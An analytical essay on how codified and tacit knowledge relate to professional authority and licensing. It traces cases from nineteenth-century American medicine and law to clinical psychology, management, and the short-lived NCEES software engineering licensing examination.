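Evidence-based medicine still leaves some decisions to judgement. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, argues that no amount of further work could turn all of that judgement into rules. He starts from the movement's leaders' own definition of evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and patient values. Expertise and values look like matters of judgement, and Thornton tries to show that evidence rests on judgement too, even though it looks like a matter of rules.

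His first example comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed scientists as they tried to copy a new type of laser that already worked in other laboratories. None succeeded using only written sources. Every scientist who built a working copy had spoken to somebody who had built one, and talking to an intermediary who had not was never enough. Collins once noticed that the new laser had thinner wires than the old one, and a graduate student agreed that this might matter. The scientist they were following correctly ignored the wires. No author could have covered this in the instructions, because the list of things that do not matter is endless.

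The laser might be only a hard case, so Thornton turns to a very easy one from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil how to count upwards in twos. The pupil counts correctly to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. The teacher protests that this is not the same rule, but every number the pupil wrote up to 1000 also fits a different rule, which is to add two until 1000 and four afterwards. The teacher could explain how to apply the rule, but the pupil could take the words of that explanation in an unexpected way too, and those of the next one. If every rule needed an interpretation before anyone could follow it, nobody could start. In practice people do follow rules, because they share reactions about what counts as going on in the same way.

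Atkinson saw a medical version of this in Edinburgh. A physician wrote a table on the blackboard for telling two kinds of arthritis apart by age, sex, painful joints and general condition, then applied it to a woman there. Her age, 53, fitted either disease. The table listed patients with one disease as generally well and those with the other as unwell. The woman insisted that she had not felt unwell, and that she had always sweated and never eaten much. The physician found in her notes that she had been feverish when she arrived, and counted her as unwell. He was probably right, but the table had no rule for choosing between her account and the recorded fever.

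Thornton still sees a use for rules. He quotes a list of steps for running a clinical trial, one of which is simply to conduct the trial, and grants that the list is a good reminder for people who already know how to run one. He would presumably think the same of an engineer's hazard checklist.

His argument is a convincing answer to anyone who hopes to replace judgement completely, but it supports professional authority less than professions may want. It applies to counting in twos as much as to surgery, so it cannot explain why surgeons have more authority than ticket sellers. Nearly everyone may also have the judgement that a rule leaves out. Jamous and Peloille's elite needed that judgement to be rare, and whether it is rare depends on the task. Collins's laser builders had a skill that others could get only through long contact with people who already had it, whereas most adults could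 probably apply a well-written form for booking patients into a clinic.

### Uncertainty and protection

Champy (2018), in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?*, tries to identify which tasks require a lot of judgement that can't be turned into rules. He borrows Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the reasoning people need when they must act in a situation that is both unique and too complex for certainty. Any work may call for some of it, but medicine, teaching, architecture and social work call for a great deal. Champy calls the professionalism that suits such work "prudential". A prudential doctor uses all the available science but may still have to bet on the most acceptable risk.

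The laser builders could not state everything they knew, but a doctor using practical wisdom may face a question to which nobody knows the answer. Champy adds that people in these occupations also disagree about the aims of their work. A doctor with a dying patient has to weigh extra weeks of life against comfort and dignity, and more trial data would not settle which to put first. Champy treats open debate about aims as the sign of a prudential activity. An observer can look for such debate without knowing whether the occupation has won any authority, which avoids the circularity that affects claims about abstraction.

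Champy uses the idea against Abbott, whose theory holds that professions compete by showing that their solutions work. In Abbott's account, the better solution prevails in the workplace within two or three years, the public accepts it after ten or twenty, and the law recognises it after twenty to fifty. Champy questions the point of legal protection that comes so late, when the winners already hold the work and the law can only freeze a division of labour that may be out of date. Protection makes sense only if clients find it very hard to tell who is competent, which is most likely where quality is a matter of judgement. On this view, the state protects professions because uncertainty makes them vulnerable. For example, a careful doctor will sometimes make the wrong judgement, and the public may take the patient's death as a sign of incompetence.

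Champy's argument is a good objection to Abbott, but it does not fit every case. Nearly a third of American personal care workers hold a licence, and uncertainty about life and death can hardly be the reason in most cases. Champy's example of social work also counts against him. In 1915 the educational reformer Abraham Flexner denied that social work was a profession. Mary Richmond replied in a 1922 book on casework, the close study of individual clients. She hardly mentioned scientific knowledge and argued from the complexity of each client's life and the uncertainty social workers must handle. As Champy concedes, the bid for recognition failed. Richmond had described a real difficulty in the work, but a legislator could reasonably ask what social workers knew that a sensible neighbour did not. Jamous and Peloille's dilemma suggests why an appeal to complexity alone was weak.

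Champy's study of French architecture shows the opposite danger, that measurable criteria can reduce the influence of professional judgement. In the 1980s and early 1990s, juries choosing designs for public buildings argued at length over whether a handsome building was better than a practical one, and accepted that nobody could settle this objectively. By the early 2000s, a technical commission measured how far each design's floor areas departed from the brief, juries spent less time in discussion, and some chairmen reminded members to be as objective as possible. The architects' work had not become more certain, but their clients had found something to measure and gave less weight to the judgement that remained.

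### Showing outsiders the rules

Professionals can sometimes meet demands for explicit rules and still keep their work hidden. Johan Alvehus calls this opaque transparency in *'It's complicated'* (Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver, 2021), a reply to claims that professions are now opening up to clients and other experts. Management consultants, for instance, sell their clients models of how to change a company, with up to 67 well-defined steps, but rarely follow the steps. If the models worked as presented, clients could buy the model and do without the consultants.

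Alvehus gives similar examples from inside firms. Junior consultants under-report their hours to please project managers and protect their careers, and everyone involved knows the figures are unreliable. An accounting firm he studied introduced a formal system listing the skills needed for promotion. Staff agreed that the system was important, but thought it even more important to show independence by getting round it. He also cites Freidson's observation that a profession under outside pressure can create new roles for some members, who deal with the controls and shield the others.

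Alvehus thinks ambiguity survives in the professions partly because it is useful to them. It gives partners in a firm room to act and helps senior people find out which juniors can cope. He admits that some ambiguity is inherent in the work, as when a doctor does not know how a patient will respond to a new treatment. His theory is hard to test, because he can read both refusal and compliance as ways of keeping autonomy. His examples come mostly from consultants and accountants, whose clients may be unable to tell a good service from a bad one even afterwards, whereas an anaesthetist who ignored 60 of 67 steps would soon face an inquest into a patient's death.

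In their half of the reply, Avnoon and Oliver consider radiologists, who now have to work with data scientists and diagnostic software. One possible response they list is that radiologists and data scientists formally use each other's systems and expertise but informally dismiss them. A hospital's records would then show that radiologists had adopted the software, although it might have little effect on their diagnoses.

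### How much codification a profession needs

This evidence suggests that an occupation needs codified knowledge to hold professional authority, but loses that authority if it codifies everything. An occupation without codified knowledge has nothing to examine newcomers on and cannot answer a rival who claims equal skill, as Richmond's social workers found. But if all its knowledge is codified, it has no reason to ask that only its own members judge the work.

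Airline pilots follow detailed procedures and checklists, and they need a licence to fly. But government regulators set the tests, and airlines and investigators can check the record of a flight to see whether the crew followed procedure. Pilots have kept their licences and their pay but given up much of the right to decide what good flying is. A law can therefore keep outsiders from doing heavily codified work, but codification still weakens a profession's authority to judge quality and decide who may enter.

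No single ratio of rules to judgement is right, and the balance shifts as each guideline leaves a little less to judgement and new treatments and disagreements add some back. To keep its authority, an occupation needs members who go on producing judgement that rivals cannot yet write down. The clinical elite of 1958 were in trouble partly because laboratory researchers had become better at producing such judgement.

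A licensing examination can test only the part of a profession's judgement that has been codified. Hardy describes how French medical training separates theory from practical ability. Theory decides students' rank in the six-year curriculum. A competitive examination at the end of the first year determines who may continue, and a national one at the end of the sixth determines which specialties they can choose from. Both are purely theoretical. After that, senior doctors judge practical ability among themselves. A head of department decides which young doctors may apply for a hospital career in the department, and many teaching posts have only one candidate, whom the department has already chosen. No outside teacher comes to watch the young doctors at work, whereas teachers in French schools of nursing and midwifery go round the wards to assess their students.

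## Did the established professions have settled knowledge before they were licensed?

Licensing laws have dates, so we can check what an occupation's members knew when each law passed. If professional authority depends on knowledge, the knowledge should predate the law. An occupation needs methods that work to be competent, but people may accept it as legitimate merely because they believe in its methods. For much of the nineteenth century, American doctors sought authority without having methods that worked.

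### American medicine won its licences twice

In the early nineteenth century, the wealthiest and best-educated American doctors formed medical societies and pressed state legislatures to let the societies issue licences. Light (1982) argues in *The Development of Professional Schools in America* that these laws were meant to honour the doctors rather than regulate them. The doctors bled their patients and dosed them with calomel, a mercury compound. Folk healers who used herbs killed fewer people.

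Patients noticed that regular doctors' treatments often did harm. Samuel Thomson, a herbalist, published a popular book of plant remedies with frightening stories of people regular doctors had made worse, and by 1833 he employed 167 agents to organise societies of followers. When regular doctors used the licensing laws against Thomson's practitioners, the societies campaigned for repeal and largely succeeded. Homeopaths, who gave extremely diluted drugs, also drew patients away, including rich ones. Regular doctors considered homeopathy equivalent to no treatment, which was often safer than the treatments they gave.

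The first round of licensing therefore supports the exclusion version of the precondition claim, because doctors got legal protection without effective knowledge but lost it once patients preferred their rivals. It also supports the competence version, though the evidence is grim.

In the second round of medical licensing, the number of American states that licensed doctors rose from none in 1870 to almost all by 1900, according to Sandvick's *Licensing American Physicians* (2014). Regular doctors first promoted the new laws to push out homeopaths and eclectics, who relied heavily on plant remedies. Later, elite regular doctors allied with educated homeopaths and eclectics. Licensing did not appeal to legislators, so the doctors combined it with public health reform.

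One of these laws ended the career of Frank Dent, who had practised in Newburg, West Virginia, since 1876. To get a certificate under the 1882 statute, a doctor had to hold a diploma from a reputable college, prove ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or pass an examination. Dent had practised for about half the required time. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the State Board of Health decided the college was not reputable. A jury convicted him of practising without a certificate, and the court fined him fifty dollars. Dent appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process of law.

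In January 1889, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Dent in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge one, so patients have to rely on a licence from an authority that can. A state could set any requirements that suited the profession and that applicants could meet by reasonable study. Field did not ask whether the doctors the state board approved cured more patients than Dent did.

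The West Virginia legislature also licensed doctors without asking whether medical knowledge was settled. A doctor could get a certificate by swearing that he had practiced for ten years, even if he had treated his patients by bleeding them. A graduate needed a diploma only from a college of his own "school of medicine", so the law did not choose between regular doctors and homeopaths, but the Board could decide which colleges were reputable.

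Field added that states might demand more of doctors as medical knowledge grew. According to *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation*, a guide to the literature, the historian James Mohr called the decision a "policy wager". In Mohr's reading, the court backed scientific training for doctors because it expected patients to benefit later. *Tell Me Mohr*, a University of Oregon account of his book, describes the ruling as ratifying the "conscious formation of a new profession".

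In 1889 doctors could vaccinate against smallpox, give quinine for malaria and digitalis for some failing hearts, and operate under ether with antiseptics. But they had no antitoxin for diphtheria, no insulin, and no drug that cured pneumonia. *Therapeutic nihilism?*, a historical review, counts at least 38 remedies in textbooks of the 1920s, many of them still in use, although those books have led some people to think that doctors could do almost nothing. That is still a modest number for the whole of medicine, more than thirty years after the Supreme Court told patients to rely on the licence.

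Abraham Flexner published his report on American and Canadian medical schools in 1910. According to CAUL's *The Flexner Report*, a chapter in an Australian open textbook, he took the Johns Hopkins medical school as his benchmark and wanted doctors to train as laboratory scientists before they entered a hospital. Reform was already well under way, although many histories credit the report with putting medical training on a scientific footing. Harvard had introduced a graded three-year course in 1871, and 43 more schools followed over the next two decades. In 1901 the state licensing boards set up a national body that could require such a course everywhere. The number of regular medical schools peaked at 130 in 1906. Laboratories were expensive, and Flexner observed that commercial medical education had "ceased to pay".

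Light argues that scientific medicine won its monopoly through both merit and an elite takeover. His best evidence for merit is that the American Medical Association had proposed very similar reforms in 1847, and no school wanted to adopt them. He argues that the reforms succeeded half a century later because graduates of the new courses had better treatments to offer. This comparison is suggestive, but by the 1890s the reformers also had support from richer universities and from licensing boards that could turn away other schools' graduates.

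Doctors were licensed before most effective treatments existed, and reformers then used licensing to force medical schools to teach the science. Medicine therefore refutes the legitimacy version if that version requires knowledge that works. It also weakens the examination version, because an examiner in 1882 could ask sensible questions about anatomy without knowing how to cure anything.

### Lawyers and ministers

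Larson points out that although law in Europe began to free itself from the church in the fourteenth century, it had no stable connection with training and examinations until the nineteenth. Most American lawyers in 1850 had trained in another lawyer's office, and a judge or a few local lawyers questioned them, often briefly, before admitting them to practice. Indiana's constitution of 1851 opened the bar to any voter of good moral character. Lawyers did have written knowledge, and many had read William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, but few had to show an examiner that they had mastered it.

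Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, set out to codify the law. In the preface to his 1871 casebook on contracts he wrote, "Law, considered as a science, consists of certain principles or doctrines." He thought the fundamental ones were few and that students could find them by reading the judgments of appeal courts. In class he asked a student to state the facts of a case and the court's reasoning, then pressed the student on the principle. Until then students had mostly listened to lectures and memorised textbooks.

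Langdell considered whether a contract exists when a letter accepting an offer is lost in the post. English courts had held that it does, from the moment of posting. Langdell reasoned that an acceptance contains a promise, and that nobody can make a promise to a person who never hears of it, so there was no contract. He dismissed as irrelevant the objection that the posting rule was fairer and suited the parties better. Most American courts kept the posting rule. Langdell's science produced clear answers that could be taught and examined, but they were not always useful to clients.

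In law, it is hard to separate knowledge that works from knowledge that others accept, because a legal argument works when a judge accepts it. A drug, by contrast, can kill a patient even if every doctor approves of it. The history of law therefore can't show which kind of knowledge a profession needs, but it does bear on when the knowledge has to be codified. American lawyers had authority in the courts long before Langdell, which counts against the claim that legitimacy or exclusion had to wait for systematic codification. Langdell's case method did help with examination, because schools could now set every student the same written problem and expect a reasoned answer.

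The American ministry had the reverse experience. Light describes how orthodox Congregationalists, unhappy with Harvard's liberal turn, founded a seminary at Andover, Massachusetts, with a three-year course that required a college education for entry. Only 42 of the 693 students it had received by 1836 had no college degree, a standard that no medical or law school matched for most of a century. But most American preachers attended neither college nor seminary, and they drew large congregations. The seminary graduates knew more theology but could not show that it helped their parishioners. In 1820 a minister named Beecher complained to Andover that its students lacked animation and must "get their mouth open".

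Ministers' codified knowledge was demanding and easy to test, yet they could not exclude self-taught rivals. No state licence protected them, so the comparison with medicine is imperfect. But Thomson's followers had shown that a licence could also fail to exclude rivals when clients saw no benefit in the learning behind it.

### Social work

In May 1915 Flexner, then the best-known critic of professional education in America, spoke to a national conference of charity workers in Baltimore. His talk, *Is Social Work A Profession?* (Flexner, 1915), listed six criteria for a profession. Professional work is intellectual and carries personal responsibility. It draws on science and learning, has a definite practical aim, and uses a technique that schools can teach. Members of a profession organise themselves and increasingly work for the public good.

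Social workers did well on most of Flexner's criteria. They needed judgement, drew on economics and medicine, held annual conferences, and found their rewards in their own conscience "and in heaven". They did badly on having a definite aim and a teachable technique. Flexner said that a doctor treats the sick person, whereas a social worker who finds illness in a family sends for the doctor, and one who finds ignorance turns to the school. He therefore saw the social worker as a mediator between professions. He also said the jobs were too varied for a compact course to prepare people for them, and an instructor had admitted to him, "We don't know just what to teach them."

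Flexner's argument is almost a pure form of the examination version of the claim. He said that nobody had marked off what social workers knew clearly enough to build a course on it. He did not say that they failed to help people. Mary Richmond seems to have understood the objection, because her *Social Diagnosis* (1917) presented casework as a technique that belonged to social workers alone, according to the University of Edinburgh's *National Conference Flexner lecture*.

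Flexner's test favoured the older professions. He drew his criteria from law, medicine and preaching, which he said everyone accepted as professions, so an occupation passed if it resembled them. He also judged medicine by its best members, dismissing the many doctors who worked by mechanical routine as holdovers who would soon disappear, but he judged social work as it stood in 1915.

Legislators did not share his criteria. He doubted that nursing was a profession and denied that pharmacy was one, because nurses and pharmacists carried out what doctors had decided, yet most states already regulated both. Every state now regulates social workers too, usually with a licence. Social work is therefore evidence against reading the exclusion version as a permanent bar. But most of those laws date from the second half of the twentieth century, when schools of social work had accreditation standards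 and a common degree, so they fit the examination version rather well.

### Clinical psychology

Psychologists obtained legal recognition while they were still arguing over whether their treatments worked. Connecticut passed the first American law on psychologists in 1945, and by 1977 every state had one. In 1952, the British psychologist Hans Eysenck published a review claiming that about two-thirds of neurotic patients improved within two years whether or not they had psychotherapy. In 1954, Paul Meehl, himself a clinician, compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well.

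Later research gave more support to psychotherapy than to the expertise of therapists. Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined 375 studies in 1977 and found that the average client ended up better off than 75% of untreated people, but that a therapist's years of experience had almost no relation to the result. In a 1979 experiment at Vanderbilt University, distressed students saw either experienced therapists or professors with a reputation for warmth, and on average the two groups of students improved about equally.

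In *House of Cards* (1994), Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that psychotherapy helps people. He denied that the licence identified those who could provide it, because research had not shown that a doctorate or long experience made a better therapist. He thought the licence mainly protected its holders' incomes and gave the public false assurance, while many holders relied on intuition and on tests such as inkblots that research did not support.

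Psychologists could fairly reply that studies of students with mild problems are weak evidence about suicidal patients, and that a licence also lets a board stop a therapist who exploits clients. Neither point shows that the knowledge behind the licence improves treatment.

Theory was no more settled. Brante describes four competing models of human behaviour that explain mental disorder and deviance, and each implies a different remedy, so an examiner who asked how to treat an unhappy man might have to accept any of four answers. In the first model, unconscious conflicts cause the trouble, and the remedy is to talk about them. In the sociological model, the causes are unequal upbringing and status, and the remedy is social reform. In the third, people act on rational calculation, so the authorities should change penalties and rewards. In the fourth, the cause is genes or brain chemistry,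 and doctors should prescribe drugs.

The licensing boards avoided this problem by basing their written examination on academic psychology, including statistics, learning and child development, where answers were easier to defend. Clinical psychology therefore gives the examination version some support, because the boards needed agreed material and found it. But that material had little proven connection with helping clients. The case refutes the legitimacy and exclusion versions if they require effective methods. It even casts doubt on the competence version, at least where the warm professors did as well as the trained therapists.

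### Management

The University of Pennsylvania founded the first American university business school in 1881, a year before West Virginia's medical law, but no state has ever required a licence to manage a company. *Management as a Profession*, by Khurana, Nohria and Penrice, compares managers with doctors and lawyers on four criteria and finds that managers lack all four: a shared body of knowledge based on accepted theory, a system of certification, a commitment to forgo maximum profit, and an enforceable code of ethics.

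Business schools have tried, without full success, to establish a body of knowledge for management. The early schools hoped to find the principles behind successful practice. Some began with useful courses the university already taught, such as accounting and commercial law, while others organised teaching by industry, with separate courses for banking, mining and lumber. By the 1930s they were settling on teaching the functions of a firm, such as finance and marketing, which still shape the curriculum. Researchers tried sociology, psychology and physiology as a foundation. From the 1970s economists supplied a dominant theory of the firm, but Khurana and colleagues think it misses much of the social life inside companies.

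Richard Barker of Cambridge University argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2010 that "management can never be a profession", as quoted in CBS News' *Maybe Management isn't a Profession After All*. He called the manager a jack-of-all-trades and said that business schools do not agree on what a manager must know. He also argued that people without a business degree run companies successfully, whereas nobody wants a nurse to perform brain surgery.

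LeClair (2010), in *Can business schools be professional schools if management is not a profession?*, sets out another part of Barker's case. Medical students learn their subject before they practise, and examiners can test them on it one part at a time. Business students have usually worked already, and they come to develop personal qualities and learn to combine many skills. This kind of learning is hard to test outside technical subjects such as accounting and finance. LeClair, who wrote for the association of business schools, replies that a professional school connects research with practice and serves a purpose beyond self-interest. But he agrees that business schools will never decide who may become a manager, since almost everyone manages something.

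Barker makes an exception for accounting, the part of business that examiners could test. New York created the title of certified public accountant, with an examination, in 1896, while the rest of business did not get a professional credential. This is not a controlled comparison, but it is good evidence for the version of the precondition that requires knowledge examiners can test.

The comparison does not establish why managers were never licensed. An accountant's signature reassures investors who never meet the accountant, while a manager answers to an employer who can check the results and dismiss the manager. Companies had no reason to let an outside body restrict whom they promote. Larson argued that large employers stood in the way of engineers' professional ambitions, and this applies even more strongly to managers. Managers might have remained unlicensed even with an excellent textbook,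 so their case is consistent with the legitimacy version but cannot confirm it.

### Brante against Saks

Sociologists disagree about how to interpret such histories, partly because they define professions differently. Harrits contrasts the two main positions in *Professional Closure Beyond State Authorization*. Brante defines professions by their scientific knowledge, while Saks defines them by their legal boundaries, following a tradition that goes back to Max Weber.

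Brante argues that a science and its profession share a model of some part of the world. Bacteriologists use the idea that microbes cause infection to explain why wounds fester, and surgeons use it to keep wounds clean. Brante defines professionals as people who intervene based on such scientific knowledge of causes, so a healer without it is not a professional even if the treatment works. By this standard, most licensed American doctors of 1820 were not professionals, since their theories of disease were mostly speculation.

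Saks accepts that an occupation may need to show some knowledge to win legal recognition, but he regards this largely as ideology, a claim to knowledge that the occupation may not have much of. His example is the British doctors of 1858.

The dispute is partly over the word "profession", which history cannot settle, but Brante also makes a causal claim. As Harrits summarises it, knowledge in the long run sets the limits within which groups can pursue power. Saks, by contrast, puts social and political power first and knowledge clearly second. Brante accepts that the social side of professions changes with circumstances, and holds that only the link between science and practice stays much the same throughout history.

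Medicine fits Brante's causal claim quite well. Doctors lost their first licences when their treatments harmed people, and their monopoly became secure only after anaesthesia, antiseptics and bacteriology gave them something better than their rivals had. The decline of the ministry also fits. Clinical psychology does not fit so far. Psychologists have been legally recognised for eight decades, and although research now supports some specific therapies, their authority did not visibly suffer when the evidence was worse. Brante's claim is about the long run, but he doesn't say how long that is, so no profession's survival could count against it.

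He also notes that a profession can lose work when its knowledge is too effective and too easy to apply. A vaccine protects people almost everywhere, and anyone can learn to inject one in five minutes, so doctors could lose that work much as librarians lost cataloguing.

Larson has moved some way between the two positions since her 1977 book on professions and markets. In her 2018 essay she admits that the book looked only at England and the United States and relied on other historians' accounts. It also treated each profession as a single actor from the start, when its members had to create that unity. She cites Elizabeth Popp Berman's research on English doctors, who had to build a modern profession before the 1858 act could recognise one.

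Evidence from France and the German states favours Saks on who gets authority first. Larson cites Matthew Ramsey's work on French medicine, which showed that a strong state could grant doctors power and privilege before they had demonstrated any superior skill. In the German states, officials rather than the professions controlled entry through strict examinations, but passing them freed educated men from dependence on powerful patrons. Larson also regrets ignoring gender. German primary school teachers tried to raise their status through better training, as secondary teachers had done, and failed because most of them were women. Their failure is strong evidence that professions do not simply gain authority in exchange for knowledge.

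She writes that professionals needed certified knowledge to present themselves to the public, but that it was never enough to defeat rivals, even those with less education. Doctors had a stronger position in the market than engineers, which allowed them to secure protection once they had effective techniques to show.

Harrits thinks knowledge and power should not be ranked, and proposes studying where they overlap. She surveyed students on 16 professional degree courses in Denmark and compared three kinds of closure: the concentration of money and education in their families, a distinctive lifestyle, and legal authorisation. These partly overlapped, but legal authorisation followed a somewhat different pattern. The response rate was low and the survey did not measure graduates' abilities, but it suggests that a state licence is a poor guide to a profession's social standing, which is a problem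 for Saks's definition.

### Knowledge that works and knowledge that people accept

No legislature in these cases required applicants to prove that their methods worked. In 1889 the Supreme Court asked only that licensing requirements suit the profession and be attainable through reasonable study. Acceptance by legislators, judges and boards was enough to win authority, so the legitimacy version of the precondition holds only if "knowledge" means knowledge that others accept.

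But a board could not write an examination from acceptance alone. It could test doctors on anatomy, psychologists on statistics, and accountants on ledgers. Social workers had nothing comparable in 1915, and most of their licences came after they had built a shared curriculum. Managers still have nothing comparable. The pattern is not strict, since West Virginia gave certificates for ten years' practice, and five or six famous occupations are a small sample and not a random one. Still, it suggests that an occupation needs something definite to teach and test to be licensed, whether or not that material is true or useful.

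Whether a profession's methods worked mattered most when clients could compare the results. A family in 1840 could see that a neighbour bled by a doctor had died, while one whom a homeopath had mostly left alone had recovered. Most people who see a therapist for anxiety feel better within a year or two, and many would have done so anyway, so they have little reason to doubt the therapist's licence and no easy way to find out whether they should.

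## What does a licensing examination require, and why did the one for software engineers end?

An occupation seems to need a definite body of knowledge to teach and test before a state will license it. American software engineers argued for two decades about whether they had one. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, decided that it was too early to license them. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes America's engineering licensing examinations, introduced one for software engineering anyway in 2013 and last gave it in 2019.

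### How examiners build a licensing examination

To become a licensed professional engineer in the United States, a candidate usually has to earn an accredited degree, gain about four years of experience and pass two examinations. The first, Fundamentals of Engineering, covers what engineering students learn, and most people take it around graduation. The second, Principles and Practice of Engineering, covers a single discipline, such as chemical or nuclear engineering. State boards grant the licences, but the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the boards, produces both examinations.

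NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2024) sets the conditions a new discipline must meet before an examination is written for it. At least one accredited university programme must teach the subject, a national society must agree to support the examination, and ten state boards must each write a letter showing that they need it. The proposers must also estimate how many people will take the examination and show that existing examinations do not cover the knowledge in question.

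A committee then lists the tasks that people in the discipline perform and the knowledge they use, and surveys practitioners on how much each item matters. According to *The Ultimate Test* (Boykin, 2016), NCEES wants at least 200 replies and checks whether different groups, such as engineers in the Northwest and the Southeast, agree. The committee turns the highest-rated items into a content outline, which sets the topics and the share of questions on each.

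Licensed engineers then write the questions, and each question needs an answer they can defend to a candidate who failed. The first national examinations, in 1966, consisted of written problems that volunteers marked by hand. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of examination services, said that getting ten people to mark alike was "difficult at best" (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2018, *The PE Exam*). In the early 2000s NCEES switched entirely to multiple choice. If a question turns out to have two correct answers, the examiners give credit for both.

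Examiners in older disciplines can write questions with one right answer because members of those disciplines have agreed on methods. A multiple-choice question might give the dimensions of a steel beam and ask what load it can carry under a named building code. The code fixes the method and the safety margin, so only one of the four options is right, even if some engineers think the code is too cautious. A question about which of two sound bridge designs is better has no single right answer.

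Examiners set the pass mark at minimal competence, the least a newly licensed engineer needs to practise safely. Testing bodies commonly ask a panel to imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for 80 questions add up to 52, the pass mark is 52. NCEES lets people who are currently developing the examination fill at most a quarter of the panel. A harder examination gets a lower pass mark, and there is no quota for how many candidates pass. Wendy Lick, who chaired the mechanical engineering committee, told Boykin that she had once thought the examination a needless hurdle. She changed her mind when she saw people with degrees and years of experience give wrong answers to questions they should have got right.

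The examiners have to repeat the work as practice changes. NCEES reviews each discipline's examination every six to eight years, and each review takes 12 to 18 months. The construction magazine ENR gives the interval for civil engineering as five to seven years. The civil revision that began in 2019 dropped a section common to all five branches of the field, because practitioners had reported in the survey that they were now more specialists than generalists.

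Preparing an examination can also improve the knowledge it covers. When NCEES moved the chemical engineering examination to computers in 2018, candidates could no longer bring their own books, so volunteers compiled a 597-page handbook in 18 months. They found errors and inconsistencies in the references engineers already used, and rechecked even the most basic equations. But they were correcting a body of knowledge that already existed, and it is less clear that a committee could create one in the same way.

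### Knowledge that goes out of date

The interval between revisions matters much more in some fields than in others. The calculation below is an illustration, and its half-lives are invented. Suppose that half of what practitioners know goes out of date every h years. The share still current after t years is then 2^(−t/h). If examiners revise the outline every r years, and it is fully up to date on the day of each revision, the average share still current between one revision and the next is

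h(1 − 2^(−r/h)) / (r ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table applies the formula to a fast-moving field, a moderate one and a slow one.

| Half-life of knowledge | Average share of examination still current, revised every 3 years | Same, revised every 7 years | Share of what a candidate learned still current 10 years after the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62% | 38% | 3% |
| 5 years | 82% | 64% | 25% |
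| 20 years | 95% | 89% | 71% |

These figures are too high, because a revision takes a year or more. If a new outline describes practice as it was 18 months earlier, the 62% in the first row falls to 37%, while the 95% in the last row falls only to 90%.

Examiners cannot change the last column. An engineer who passes at 28 in the fast-moving field and learns nothing afterwards has almost no current knowledge left at 38, however often the examiners revise the examination for new candidates. Only continuing education or a second examination would help.

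The illustration treats all knowledge as ageing at one rate, but in a real occupation some knowledge lasts longer than the rest. What a programmer knows about a particular tool may be useless in three years, while logic hardly changes. In *Software Engineering—Missing in Action* (2011), David Parnas, a software engineering researcher in Canada and a prominent supporter of licensing, wrote that engineers learn basic mathematics and science, as well as current procedures, so that they can understand new technology when it arrives. Examiners in a fast-moving field could therefore test the lasting knowledge, though it may have little to do with the mistakes practitioners are making this year.

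### Texas asks for help

In 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made Don Bagert the first licensed software engineer in the United States. It later licensed more than 60 others based on their experience, according to *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012). The board also wanted an examination, and asked for help from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The two societies had been working together since 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession, and their joint projects included a code of ethics, a curriculum and a guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK).

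In May 1999 ACM's council voted to oppose the licensing of software engineers as premature. It thought that a licence would do little for the quality and reliability of software, and promised to help develop a core body of knowledge. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article setting out the council's reasons, starts from the Texas board's stated aim of public safety. An advisory panel had agreed that nobody knew how to make a test that could assure that the people who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public. Structural engineers had building codes, but programmers had no equivalent, and they lacked even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound.

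No licence could meet that standard. Medical examiners do not promise that a doctor will never harm a patient, and engineering examiners promise only minimal competence. The comparison with building codes is a stronger point, because codes give many engineering questions a single defensible answer.

The council's argument about false assurance is also better than its standard for a test. According to the article, if ACM helped to write the examination, it would "lull people into thinking" that experts knew how to assure safety when they did not. A licence gives false assurance when people believe it certifies more than the examiners tested, and the harm depends on how those people then behave. A hospital might skip an independent inspection of the software in its infusion pumps because a licensed engineer had signed the design, and patients would be worse off than if nobody had held a licence.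 If the hospital inspects the pumps anyway, a weak licence wastes little beyond the candidates' time and fees. The council offered no evidence about which was more likely. Its reasoning would also have counted against licensing American doctors in the 1880s.

Several council members also suspected that engineering regulators, which depended on licence fees, saw programmers as a source of new income. The regulators had sued a university in Newfoundland for teaching "software engineering" outside its engineering college.

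Some members of the advisory panel had hoped that a licence would help the field mature, but ACM's council judged the possible harm greater than any possible good. In June 2000 the council withdrew ACM from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee's work assumed that software engineers belonged under the existing licence for professional engineers.

### Knight and Leveson's reasons

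ACM had meanwhile set up a task force on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could cause unacceptable losses such as deaths. The task force unanimously concluded that licensing engineers who work on such software under the existing system would be neither practical nor effective, as its chairs reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002).

Some of their reasons concern knowledge. A licensing examination needs a recorded, comprehensive body of knowledge, and they found no agreed one for safety-critical software. Different systems call for different techniques, and researchers had scientifically evaluated relatively few of those techniques. Safety-critical software was supposed to justify the licence, but the obvious source for the examination was SWEBOK, and its team had deliberately left out the special knowledge that software requires,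 such as how to build systems that must respond within a fixed time.

Knight and Leveson also doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill in building safety-critical software. NCEES would have found it hard to return to written answers, because candidates who had lost marks on them had brought legal challenges. Knight and Leveson didn't think examiners could keep up with computing by revising the exam every three years, and NCEES later reported a revision cycle of six to eight years. Most states granted licences for life and required no further study, so somebody who had graduated in 1970 and learned nothing since could still hold one.

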